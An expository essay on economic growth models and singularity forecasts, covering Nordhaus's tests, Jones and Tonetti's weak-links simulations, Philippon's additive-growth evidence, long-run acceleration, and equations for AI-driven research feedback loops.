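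The sixth test addresses the objection that statisticians underestimate how fast computers are improving. If so, an airline that used better computers would seem to become more productive for no visible reason. Nordhaus found no general pattern like this, but one of his supporting calculations is wrong. Consumers' purchases of information technology come to about 2.5% of GDP, and he writes that underestimating their progress by 10 points a year would hide 0.025 points of growth. The correct figure is 0.25 points, a quarter of measured productivity growth at the time. His conclusion still holds, because a constant error would make growth look too low but would not hide an acceleration.

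In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year when capital receives about 80% of income. If capital's share of income keeps rising as it has since 2000, it would reach that level around 2100. Information capital would take more than a century to reach a similar share of the capital stock. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near.

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) has more recent figures that allow a rough rerun of the third test. Capital's share of income in American private business rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, or about 0.4 points a year. At that pace it would reach 80% around 2120, slightly later than the earlier estimate. But extending a trend can't show whether it will break. All these figures describe an economy in which computers did calculations and people did most of the thinking, and the forecast is that this will change.

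### Automation with essential tasks

Nordhaus's model treats labour as a single input. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (circulated in 2017, published in 2019), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones divide work into many tasks, which machines gradually take over. Every task is essential, so doing more of one can't make up for neglecting another.

New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* works through a simplified version in which each step of technological progress takes twice as much inventors' time as the one before. If only people invent and the population doubles every century, each step takes a century. If robots do all the inventing, and each step lets the economy build ten times as many robots, each step takes a fifth as long as the last. The first step takes 100 years, the second 20 and the third 4, so infinitely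 many steps fit into 125 years.

Suppose that machines take over 2.3% of people's remaining tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the tasks that are left. Together with population growth of 0.7%, this increases the number of inventors on each remaining task by 3% a year, which doubles it every 23 years. Each step of progress therefore takes 23 years, whether machines do 1% of the tasks or 99%. Growth depends on how quickly machines take over tasks, until they do all of them and growth explodes.

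This fits recent decades, when word processors, statistical software and search engines took over many research tasks and growth did not visibly accelerate. But the result depends on every task being essential. If a laboratory could replace most of its experiments with more data analysis, robots that only analyse data would have nearly the same effect as robots that do everything.

### Weak links

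Jones and Tonetti use this idea to simulate the American economy. Machines and workers are perfect substitutes within each task, so their contributions add, but the elasticity of substitution between tasks is only 0.3. A machine can therefore replace workers completely in one task, while the tasks that people still do, the "weak links", hold back total output.

To estimate how automation has spread, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share of them machines did in different years. Across private business, the share rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023. They calculate that machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. If automation had stopped spreading in 1950, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened, even though the machines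 already in use would have kept improving.

The argument for a low elasticity of substitution between tasks is based partly on published estimates for capital and labour. A literature review puts the average elasticity between capital and labour at 0.3, while one recent study finds 0.4 to 0.5 and another finds 0.5 to 0.7. These figures are upper limits for the elasticity between tasks, because some of the substitution economists observe is machines taking over new tasks.

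They also point out that the share of business income going to the owners of computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, despite the enormous growth in computing power. Prices fell faster than use grew, as expected with an elasticity below one. This is probably the best single piece of evidence against the view that cheap computing will take over the economy by itself.

With such a low elasticity, even perfect machines have limited effects. If some tasks account for a share *s* of GDP and machines become infinitely productive at them, output rises by a factor of

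(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ*/(1 − *σ*))

Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. An infinite supply of it would raise output by about 2% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, and by less than 1% if it is 0.3. Jones and Tonetti also consider all cognitive work that workers could do remotely, which they take to be a third of GDP. Infinite productivity in that work would raise output by a little under 20% at an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and would more than triple it at 0.75.

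These estimates are too low in one respect, because the formula assumes that all other inputs stay where they are. Millions of accountants and programmers would presumably move to other work. If everything the economy now spends on cognitive work could shift to the remaining tasks and be equally useful there, output would rise by 78% instead of a fifth, at the same elasticity of 0.3. The true figure lies somewhere between, depending on how well people can retrain for the remaining tasks.

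### The simulated future

In the full simulation, automation also speeds up research, and research produces better machines, which lead to more automation. Jones and Tonetti run the simulation at two speeds.

If AI continues the historical pattern, growth accelerates slowly, from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is then 13% higher than under constant growth. Jones and Tonetti put this figure at 19% in an earlier draft, from January 2026, and they warn in both drafts that the numbers may change.

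If AI makes every machine improve as fast as those in the computer industry have, growth passes 6% a year by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the essential tasks. This version starts with growth of 4.2%, about twice the actual rate, so the economy isn't on that path yet. In the May slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) calls the scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere" and shows growth reaching 13%.

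Long-run growth depends on whether machines can eventually do every task. If they can, growth explodes at either speed. If people must always do 3% of the tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. At the slower speed, though, these two futures look the same for about 75 years.

The historical estimates from ChatGPT are the main reason for caution. If machines had taken over tasks only half as fast as it judged, the advantage of machines over people in private business would drop from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. The long-run forecast changes just as much. Jones and Tonetti summarise the strength of the feedback loop in a number, Φ. If Φ is below one and the population grows at a rate *n*, long-run growth in their middle case, where the share of tasks done by people shrinks towards zero without reaching it, is

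Φ × *n* ÷ (1 − Φ)

With 1% population growth and their value of 0.95 for Φ, economic growth very gradually approaches 19% a year. Halving the rate of automation in their rule of thumb for estimating Φ gives about 0.57, which reduces long-run growth to only a little over 1%. The finding that weak links delay an explosion seems solid, but the length of the delay depends on estimates that nobody has yet checked by hand.

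### If AI can do every task

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of this disagreement to weak links. Optimists reply that the weak links are people, and that AI and robots together could replace people in almost every task. Jones and Tonetti list the economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) and Epoch AI (GATE model, 2025) among those who think automating the production of both goods and ideas could lead to explosive growth.

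Despite his conclusion, Nordhaus gives a good example of why removing the last worker matters. Cutting a plane's crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but cutting it to zero makes output per pilot infinite, and the airline can then expand without finding any pilots.

Growth could accelerate gradually even under full automation. Suppose that machines do all the work and that a dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, the ratio in Jones and Tonetti's simulation. If people invest a fifth of output and 5% of the capital wears out each year, the capital stock grows by 3% a year (0.2 × 40% − 5%). If the machines also get 4% better each year, output grows by about 7%. After eighteen years, a dollar of capital yields 80 cents and growth is about 15%. After another eighteen, growth is about 31%. But if robots were so cheap that a dollar of capital yielded two dollars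 of output from the beginning, growth would start at almost 40%. The price of a robot relative to the value of its work therefore matters about as much as whether robots can do the work.

Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that they expect people to keep doing for decades, such as caring for a confused dementia patient at night, rewiring an old building and running a kindergarten class. In reply, the blogger Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that growth will reach at least 30% a year by 2040. On this view, the elasticity between human and machine tasks stops mattering once people do none of the essential ones, and energy becomes the main constraint.

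The logic is sound, but the dates are poorly supported. They rest largely on AI's rapid progress in cognitive tests, which the blogger assumes will carry over to physical work, and on two papers about robot dexterity. Energy could also limit physical work much more than it has limited computing. Nordhaus calculates that the energy needed for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since the first electronic computers. The energy needed to melt steel cannot fall nearly as much, because good furnaces already use not much more than the physical minimum.

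Bayesian Investor also suggests that some jobs that resist automation, perhaps including dementia care and sport, don't matter for growth. Whether that is true depends on the outcome being forecast. Factories run by robots could double their production every year while nurses and athletes worked much as they do now. The number of machines would then grow explosively, but Baumol's disease would apply to GDP, because people would spend more and more of their income on the nurses and athletes.

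Economists who take AI seriously tend to expect something between ordinary growth and an economic explosion. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, accept that AI capabilities are already exploding, but consider economic growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within the next 10 to 15 years. They think 4% to 5% is more reasonable. Jones (2026), in *AI与我们的经济未来*, a Chinese translation of an essay he wrote before joining Anthropic, says that growth could exceed 5% a year, more than twice the American average of the past 150 years, if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links.

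### What would separate the two views

GDP is a poor guide for now, since it can look much the same for decades whether or not weak links are permanent. Wages don't help much either, because they can rise in both cases. If weak links persist, the work that only people can do becomes more valuable. Jones gives the example of radiologists, who are now more numerous and better paid, even though the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them. But wages also rise in Nordhaus's singularity, where they grow by 200% a year by year 80, even as labour's share of income falls towards zero.

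The share of income that goes to computers and robots is more informative. If AI is replacing labour across the economy, this share should climb well above 3% even as the price of computing keeps falling. If it stays flat or falls, cheap computing still faces the same limits. Investment in data centres cannot replace this measure, because companies can spend heavily on equipment that never earns much.

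A second useful measurement is the rate at which machines take over tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses have automated about 2% of the remaining tasks each year since 1950. At that rate, people would still be doing more than 90% of their current tasks in 2030, whereas Bayesian Investor expects machines to be better than people by then at every task that growth requires. Researchers could settle much of this disagreement by following a fixed list of physical jobs, including rewiring and night care, and recording each year the hourly price of a robot's work and how often a person has to step in.

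## Whether progress adds a fixed amount or a fixed percentage

In almost every growth model, including those of Nordhaus and of Jones and Tonetti, some measure of technology improves by a percentage each year. In *Additive Growth*, Philippon tested this assumption against the simplest alternative, that technology improves by a fixed amount each year. He used TFP as the measure of technology and found that the fixed amount gives better forecasts.

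His two equations are

exponential: *A*(*t* + *n*) = *A*(*t*) × e^(*gn*)

additive: *A*(*t* + *n*) = *A*(*t*) + *bn*

where *A*(*t*) is TFP in year *t*, *n* is the number of years ahead, *g* is a constant growth rate and *b* is a constant yearly gain.

Suppose TFP is 100 and rises by 1 a year. It is growing by 1% now, but after a century it reaches 200, and the same gain of 1 is only 0.5% growth. An economist who expects a constant percentage will therefore see a slowdown, even though TFP still rises by the same amount each year.

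Philippon thinks productivity in the United States has grown by a fixed amount each year. If total factor productivity (TFP) is set to 1 in 1947, it has risen by about 0.025 a year since then. That increase amounted to growth of 2.5% at first, 1.25% after forty years and 1% after sixty. Economists have spent decades trying to explain why American productivity growth slowed, but in the additive model the slowdown needs no further explanation, because the same yearly increase is a smaller percentage of a higher TFP.

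### Comparing the forecasts

Both models fit American TFP from 1947 to 1983 about equally well, so it is more useful to compare their predictions for the next 36 years. TFP rose from 1 to about 1.9 in the first period. By 2019 it had reached about 2.7, close to the 2.8 or so expected from repeating the same yearly gains and well below the 3.5 or so expected from repeating the same percentage growth.

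A single split of the data could be misleading, so Philippon also made a new forecast for every year, using only earlier data and giving recent years more weight. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square) as a percentage of average TFP in the sample.

| Data | Years ahead | Additive model | Exponential model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1947–2019 | 10 | 4.7% | 6.4% |
| United States, 1947–2019 | 20 | 6.9% | 11.2% |
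| United States, 1890–2019 | 10 | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| United States, 1890–2019 | 20 | 14.5% | 20.9% |
| Average of 23 countries, 1890–2019 | 10 | 13.0% | 17.1% |
| Average of 23 countries, 1950–2019 | 10 | 10.2% | 16.2% |

Distinguishing the two models requires data over a long period. At 2% growth, they differ after ten years by only about 2% of the starting level (1.22 for a fixed percentage, 1.20 for a fixed amount), which is twice a measurement error of 1%. At 0.3% growth, the difference takes almost seventy years to get that large.

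To see how often chance would produce such a result, Philippon simulated 5,000 economies in which TFP grew exponentially, with the average growth and volatility of the post-war United States. In about 2% of them, the additive model won by as much as it did in the real data. Among those where growth happened to slow down, it did so in about 4%. But these slowdowns were all chance variation around a constant average growth rate, so the simulation doesn't cover an economy whose underlying percentage growth rate fell, for example because firms had used up the best applications of electricity. Over a few decades, that economy would be very hard to tell from an additive one.

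The additive model also gave smaller errors than the exponential one in each of the 23 countries. In Taiwan, which was not among them, TFP rose from 0.2 in 1955 to 1 in 2017. If it had risen by the same amount each year, the gain would have been about 0.013 a year, and the growth rate would have fallen from more than 6% to 1.3%.

These results are weaker evidence than they look, because poor countries can copy technology from rich ones, and their growth slows as they run out of things to copy, whatever happens at the frontier. The yearly gain also did not always stay fixed. In the euro area it fell by more than half after 1990, from 3.7% to 1.6% of the American level of 1947, and it fell about as steeply in Japan. Philippon regards these as real slowdowns, which are hard to see with the exponential model because growth appears to slow everywhere under it. The United States is the best test,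 since it was probably at the frontier throughout.

### The breaks around 1650, 1830 and 1930

A single straight line can't describe TFP over the whole of history. If American TFP had always risen by its post-war yearly amount, it would have been zero in 1907. Philippon proposes that the yearly gain stays the same for a century or more and then jumps. He traces the frontier with British data before 1930 and American data afterwards, setting TFP to 1 in 1930.

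| Period | TFP at the start | Gain per year | Growth at the start | Growth at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1650 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1650–1830 | 0.3 | 0.001 | 0.35% | 0.2% |
| 1830–1930 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.9% | 0.5% |
| 1930–2020 | 1 | 0.042 | 4.2% | 0.9% |

Philippon links the last two jumps to general purpose technologies, inventions that change most industries. The jump around 1930 came when American firms were adopting electricity and the internal combustion engine on a large scale, decades after their invention. The jump around 1650 is harder to explain because it came before the Industrial Revolution. Philippon has no figures on hours worked then and estimates TFP from income per person, so some of the apparent progress may come from people working longer hours.

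The size of the last jump is also doubtful. The yearly gain rises ninefold in 1930, the year the series switches from Britain to the United States. In Philippon's figures for the United States alone, the gain rises about 3.4-fold, from 0.017 to 0.057 on a scale where TFP in 1890 is 1.

For singularity forecasts, the jumps in the yearly gain matter more than the linear growth between them. In Philippon's proposed model of the very long run, a new general purpose technology has a 0.5% to 1% chance each year of resetting the yearly gain to some percentage of TFP at that moment. If these percentages and the waiting times between resets don't change systematically, each era on average multiplies TFP by a similar factor, and growth over many eras is exponential. *Additive Growth* therefore has technology adding to TFP within an era and multiplying it from one era to the next.

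His probabilities imply a chance of between 12% and 22% of another jump within any 25 years. That estimate rests on three events.

Jason Crawford, who writes The Roots of Progress, a blog about the history of technology, found the twentieth-century evidence compelling but the account of the jumps incomplete. Growth has accelerated over the very long run, so the jumps should be getting larger or more frequent, and random jumps with a constant probability don't explain why. He also asked why computers had not caused a jump. That jump may still come, since the one from electricity didn't arrive until the 1930s. He thinks no existing model explains both the acceleration over millennia and the slowdown of recent decades.

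### A stricter test

A line that can bend wherever the data do will often fit better than a single exponential curve, even when the true process is exponential. An additive model with fluctuations of a fixed size could also fit better because it describes the fluctuations well, even if it is wrong about the trend. In percentage terms, American TFP was more than three times as volatile before the Second World War as after it, but in absolute terms its volatility hardly changed.

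In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) deal with both problems. (This is Callum Jones of the Federal Reserve Board, not Charles Jones, who wrote about recipes and weak links.) They let the trend drift in both models, so the exponential model can have a falling growth rate. For every year since 1890, each model uses the data up to then to give a probability distribution for American TFP ten years later. They score each model by adding up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the actual outcomes.

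They start by giving the exponential model a 90% chance of being right and update this as the scores come in. Because small errors in the assumptions can make such calculations far too confident, they count only a quarter of the difference in scores. For example, a lead of 20 for the additive model would turn odds of 9 to 1 against it into about 16 to 1 in its favour. Counting the full difference would make the odds about 50 million to 1 in its favour.

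The additive model's weight stays near its initial 10% until the 1970s, then rises to almost 100% and remains there apart from a dip in the 2000s. The weights barely move when only the 1909 to 1949 data from Robert Solow's 1957 study are used, so Solow had no good reason to reject exponential growth.

The result holds when the exponential model gets one more break than the additive one, and when the size of the fluctuations can change several times in both. If we compare only the central forecasts, without their probabilities, the additive model's mean squared error is still less than half the exponential model's (0.068 against 0.158). These checks answer the objection about flexible lines, at least for American data, but they don't prove that the yearly gain is constant. Jones and colleagues say they can reject strong upward curvature, but not every model with weaker curvature.

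Abroad, the additive model has smaller ten-year forecast errors than the fixed-percentage model in 22 of 23 countries. The exception is Greece in the list of errors but Ireland in the accompanying text. The result for China is ambiguous because TFP there stagnated until about 1980 and growth picked up again between 2000 and 2010.

Jones and colleagues have narrowed their claims. Their February 2026 draft reports strong evidence "across countries and time periods". In the July version, they claim strong evidence only for the United States, where they call growth "conditionally additive", and describe the international data as consistent with that.

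### What professional forecasters expect

Jones and colleagues also examine the ten-year forecasts of American productivity growth that the Survey of Professional Forecasters has collected since 1992. After converting these forecasts to TFP, they find that the additive model explains them far better than the exponential one. It also predicted actual TFP better than the forecasters did, especially between 2010 and 2020. The forecasts of the White House Council of Economic Advisers look additive as well, except for the optimistic ones of 2017 to 2021.

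This adds little to the case, because forecasters who believed in exponential growth but lowered their growth rate after each disappointing year would produce much the same numbers.

The forecasters' expectations have also changed since 2022, when the study's data end. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) reports that the median ten-year forecast rose from 1.3% a year in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. With fixed yearly gains, the percentage growth rate would slowly fall, so the forecasters now seem to expect something like a new jump, though they may be wrong.

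### Fixed gains in TFP, growing gains in income

Because TFP is a remainder, its path depends on what economists count as labour and capital. Philippon's series includes the effect of better education. When he removes it, the yearly gains shrink slightly over time, though the decline isn't statistically significant. Americans can't repeat the twentieth century's expansion of schooling, so future gains could be smaller even if the additive model is right.

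Whether progress adds a fixed amount also depends on whether it is measured by TFP or by output per hour. TFP multiplies the contribution of labour and capital, and a more productive economy also accumulates more capital. If capital earns a third of income, output per hour eventually rises in proportion to TFP to the power 1.5. As TFP rises from 1 to 2 to 3, output per hour rises from 1 to 2.8 to 5.2, so the second step adds more than the first. Incomes can therefore rise by larger and larger amounts while their percentage growth falls towards zero.

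The choice of model greatly affects ordinary forecasts. Philippon estimates that, with a constant population, American GDP would double between 2020 and 2060 if growth were exponential, but would rise by 59% if it were additive.

The models also differ in what would have happened if the jump of 1930 had come in 1910. American GDP today would be about twice as large under the exponential model and about 15% larger under the additive model. Philippon finds the doubling wildly implausible. Many people would agree, but that judgment rests on intuition, and the forecasts are much better evidence.

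### Are ideas getting harder to find?

In the first version of his paper, Philippon concludes that new ideas "add to our stock of knowledge; they do not multiply it". This goes further than his evidence, because he observes total TFP, not individual ideas. TFP could rise in a straight line even if every useful idea multiplied it, provided researchers found fewer useful ideas as technology advanced.

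Philippon offers a reason why ideas might add rather than multiply. In the standard models, the number of new ideas is proportional to the number that already exist. For this to hold, if a microscope leads to a drug that improves health, the drug would also have to help build a better microscope, which would lead to more drugs, and so on. He thinks computer chips might fit this pattern, but services hardly could without a true AI revolution.

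A further difficulty is that the amount of research has grown enormously while TFP gains have not. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) divides the percentage growth rate of technology by the effective number of researchers. In the American economy, research effort has risen about 23-fold since the 1930s and this ratio has fallen about 41-fold, so the paper concludes that ideas are getting much harder to find.

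That conclusion depends on measuring progress in percentages, and for computer chips it depends entirely on this. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of chip research, measured as percentage growth per researcher. But between 1971 and 2014 the number of transistors on a chip rose about 3 million-fold, and so did the number added each year. Research effort rose only 18-fold, so each researcher was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors in 2014 as in 1971. Alexey Guzey and colleagues made this objection in 2021, and Philippon concludes that Moore's law lies between additive and exponential growth.

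Measuring progress in fixed amounts instead of percentages makes much less difference for the whole economy. If the yearly gain in TFP has been constant since the 1930s while research effort rose 23-fold, the gain per researcher has still fallen 23-fold. Philippon accepts that his model doesn't explain this decline.

One equation covers all these cases:

yearly gain in TFP = *c* × research effort × *A*^*r*

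Here *c* is a constant and *r* is the returns parameter, the power to which the technology level is raised. With constant research effort, growth is exponential if *r* is 1 and additive if *r* is 0. Jones and colleagues conclude from their results that *r* is close to 0, but that follows only if research effort has been roughly constant. If effort rose 23-fold while TFP rose almost fivefold and the yearly gain stayed the same, *r* must be about −2. Each doubling of TFP would then cut the gain from a given amount of research to a quarter.

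They could reply that official research figures leave out much of what inventors and engineers do, especially before the Second World War, so true effort may have grown less than those figures suggest. The value of *r* would then lie between −2 and 0. Either way, the line may be straight only because rising effort happened to offset falling returns for ninety years. If so, we should not expect it to continue once research effort grows much faster or stops growing.

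### Acceleration over millennia

Over much longer periods, even the percentage growth rate has risen. *Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) gives rough annual rates for four dates.

| Year | Countries in the data | Growth in consumption per person | Population growth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 2 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 1825 | 7 | 0.8% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| 1905 | 29 | 1.3% | 0.9% | 2.2% |
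| 1995 | more than 100 | 2.0% | 1.4% | 3.4% |

The economy doubles in about 170 years at the first total and in about 20 at the last. Hanson extended the trend in saving that he inferred from these figures and estimated that explosive growth might arrive in about 150 years. Population growth has since fallen below 1% a year, so this part of the trend has reversed.

The economist Michael Kremer gave the best-known explanation of the acceleration in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. For most of history, better technology also meant more food, which meant more people. In his model the percentage growth rate of the population is therefore proportional to its size, which is hyperbolic growth. His data fit this fairly well until the 1960s. The population grew by 0.06% a year between AD 1 and 1500,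 from about 170 million to about 425 million, and by about 1.3% a year between 1900 and 1990.

Kremer also used a test that doesn't depend on the shape of this curve. When the ice sheets melted, rising seas cut the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from one another. By about 1500, the larger regions generally had more advanced technology, and the people on Flinders Island had died out. But five regions are a small sample, and the Old World also had better crops and animals to domesticate.

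In *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson later divided the same history into three periods of steady exponential growth. The world economy doubled roughly every 225,000 years when people lived by hunting and every 900 years when they lived by farming, and it doubles about every 15 years in the industrial era. The first transition made growth about 250 times as fast, and the second about 60 times. Another jump of this size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Hanson treated this as a weak hint, which seems right for a pattern based on two transitions.

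In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman fitted a hyperbolic model with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. In the fitted model, the median date at which output becomes infinite is 2047. Roodman didn't take this literally, and recent growth has been slower than the model predicts. On a smooth hyperbola that ends in 2047, the growth rate doubles whenever the remaining time halves, so it should have doubled between 1991 and 2019, but it stayed at around 3% a year.

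All of these models rest on poor data. Nobody recorded world output before modern times, and scholars mostly estimate it by multiplying a guess at the population by an income close to subsistence. A series built this way can't independently confirm a theory in which population follows technology and incomes stay at subsistence. Early estimates are also centuries or millennia apart, so they miss any booms and collapses in between. Even for Britain, which has unusually good records, the series Philippon uses has one figure for the year 1000 and annual figures only from 1252. The overall acceleration is hardly in doubt, because the modern rate can't have lasted long. A population of 2 growing by 1% a year would pass 8 billion in about 2,200 years. But the data aren't good enough to show whether the acceleration followed a smooth hyperbola or came in a few sudden jumps.

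### How fixed gains can accelerate

Progress can follow a straight line over decades and still accelerate over millennia. In Philippon's account, the gains stay fixed until a new general purpose technology raises them. Kremer's population mechanism can also produce this pattern, even if every idea adds a fixed amount.

Suppose that land earns a third of income, labour earns the rest, and the population grows until everyone is back at subsistence. Doubling TFP then supports eight times as many people. If each person still adds the same amount to TFP, the yearly gain is eight times as large, and the percentage growth rate is four times as large. Growth is therefore hyperbolic even though each person adds only a fixed amount, because the number of people rises so fast.

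This feedback loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. In most countries, better technology now raises incomes instead of population, which may be why the hyperbolic models fail in recent decades.

Philippon's results therefore count against forecasters who extend a constant percentage, and even more against those who expect ordinary progress to lead gradually to a singularity. They provide little evidence about whether another jump is coming. If AI caused one as large as his estimate for 1930, TFP growth at the frontier would rise from about 0.9% to about 4% a year. TFP would double in about 24 years, and growth would by then have fallen to about 2%. That would transform living standards but fall far short of a singularity. A singularity would require jumps at ever shorter intervals, or something that restored Kremer's loop, such as AI systems that do research and whose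 numbers grow with the technology they produce.

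## When one improvement speeds up the next

AI that does AI research is the strongest argument for treating technology as a multiplier. In Kremer's loop, better technology took generations to produce more people to have ideas. A company that makes its AI model twice as efficient can immediately run twice as many copies on the same chips, and if those copies do research, the next improvement should come sooner.

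Each improvement in AI gives an AI company more researchers but may leave them with harder problems. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on which effect is larger, so Good was too confident when he wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could design better machines. People in the industry now take the possibility seriously. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) has 22 contributors, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton.

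### The self-improvement equation

One equation covers the main possibilities:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^*r*

Here *A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how fast it rises, *k* is a constant and *r* is the returns parameter. Growth is linear if *r* is 0, exponential if *r* is 1 and hyperbolic if *r* is above 1.

The similar equation for national TFP treated research effort as a separate quantity. When AI does the research, effort rises with *A*, so *r* has to include that effect as well. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord shows how in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. He starts from a research equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

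d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The other two symbols describe two kinds of diminishing returns:

- *λ* measures how well researchers work side by side. If it is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 41% faster, because they duplicate one another's work. Jones assumes that it is never above 1.
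- *β* measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If it is 0, a given amount of research always raises technology by the same percentage. If it is 1, the research always adds the same amount. If it is 2, the amount halves each time technology doubles.

Now suppose that AI systems can do research as well as people, and let *A* be their computational efficiency. A company with computing power *C* then has *C* × *A* AI researchers. Replacing *L* with this number gives

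d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*)

If computing power is fixed, this is the self-improvement equation with

*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*

Growth is therefore hyperbolic only if *λ* is greater than *β*. If new ideas merely add to the stock, *β* is 1 and *r* equals *λ*, which is at most 1, so no singularity follows while computing power stays fixed.

Even so, additive ideas can produce exponential growth. If *λ* is also 1, each idea adds the same amount to efficiency, and each gain in efficiency adds the same number of researchers, who find more ideas. The table shows this case and four others. In each, efficiency starts at 1 and at first rises by 0.5 a year.

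| *λ* | *β* | *r* | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −1 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 4 | 12 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.7 | 7.4 | 148 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 4 | infinite | – |

Ord calls the result a labour explosion because *A* here measures efficiency, not intelligence. He regards the model as a rough lower bound, since AI systems could also use their research to become more intelligent. The lower bound seems right once AI can do everything a researcher does, but the model assumes AI can already do so.

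### Why AI software may differ from the national economy

The first row of the table uses the *β* of 3 that follows from the lowest estimate for American TFP. If AI software behaved like the national economy, progress would still be slower than linear even if AI replaced every researcher.

There is little reason to expect AI software to follow the additive pattern of national total factor productivity. The national figure averages over hospitals, building sites and restaurants, where a new idea rarely helps anyone find the next one. AI software has also improved far too fast to look additive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. If efficiency had risen by a fixed amount each year, it would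 have improved about a hundredfold in the first year and by only 17% in the last.

Estimating *r* requires dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. AI companies have been spending far more on research, so efficiency could grow fast even if *r* were low. When both growth rates are steady, this ratio equals *λ* ÷ *β* in Jones's equation, so a ratio above 1 would mean hyperbolic growth if AI could supply all of the research effort.

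In their main calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple every year. The ratio *r* is then exactly 1, on the border between exponential and hyperbolic growth. But the estimates of efficiency growth they list range from 1.5-fold a year for small models to tenfold for the whole process of building a model. If effort triples in every case, *r* ranges from about 0.4 to 2.1, so these data don't show whether it is above 1.

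### Computing power as a limit

Research effort in that ratio includes the computing power researchers use for experiments. Extra AI researchers can design more experiments, but they still have to wait for chips to run them. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing power for experiments and other preliminary work, and about 10% for the final training of the models it released.

Suppose that researchers account for a third of the cost of research and computing power for the rest, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Doubling the number of researchers then raises research effort by only 26%. In Jones's equation, *λ* ÷ 3 replaces *λ*, so growth is hyperbolic only if *β* is below one third. If the two are poorer substitutes than this, the effect of extra researchers shrinks towards zero as their number grows, just as going ever faster on half of a journey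 saves less and less time.

Two of the paper's nine contributors had earlier tried to measure this elasticity by looking at how AI companies respond to changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power, but the results were inconclusive. It is also unclear whether experiments have to get bigger as the models do. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give teams random amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

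A fixed amount of computing power could also limit the value of the ideas themselves. Algorithms have improved faster for large models than for small ones, which suggests that some good ideas only pay off at scale. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of *A* and *T*) × *T*

where *T* is the computing power for training. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing until the company buys more chips. Real algorithms are unlikely to have such a sharp cut-off, but the example shows how past progress could overstate what better algorithms would achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

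Data could be another limit. Much of what looks like algorithmic progress may come from better training data. Companies can filter their existing data only once, though AI systems might help create new training exercises.

### Loops through the rest of the economy

Computing power grows if better AI brings in money to buy more of it. Suppose a company's computing power rises in proportion to the efficiency of its AI. Doubling efficiency then quadruples the number of AI researchers, because the company has twice as many chips and each runs twice as many copies. The returns parameter becomes 1 + 2*λ* − *β*. Even with purely additive ideas, growth is hyperbolic if *λ* is above one half.

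Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) build a general model of such feedback loops in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In their model, research in one field can raise the productivity of research in others, and higher output pays for more research. They find that growth becomes explosive if the loops' combined effect outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

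Examining each field separately can miss an acceleration. Suppose that a 1% improvement in either software or chips speeds up progress in that field by 0.7% and in the other by 0.4%. Neither field could sustain an acceleration on its own. But if both improve by 1%, progress in each speeds up by 1.1%, which is more than the improvement itself, so the percentage growth rate rises.

This is a precise version of Kurzweil's claim that technologies reinforce one another, and researchers can test it by measuring the four percentages.

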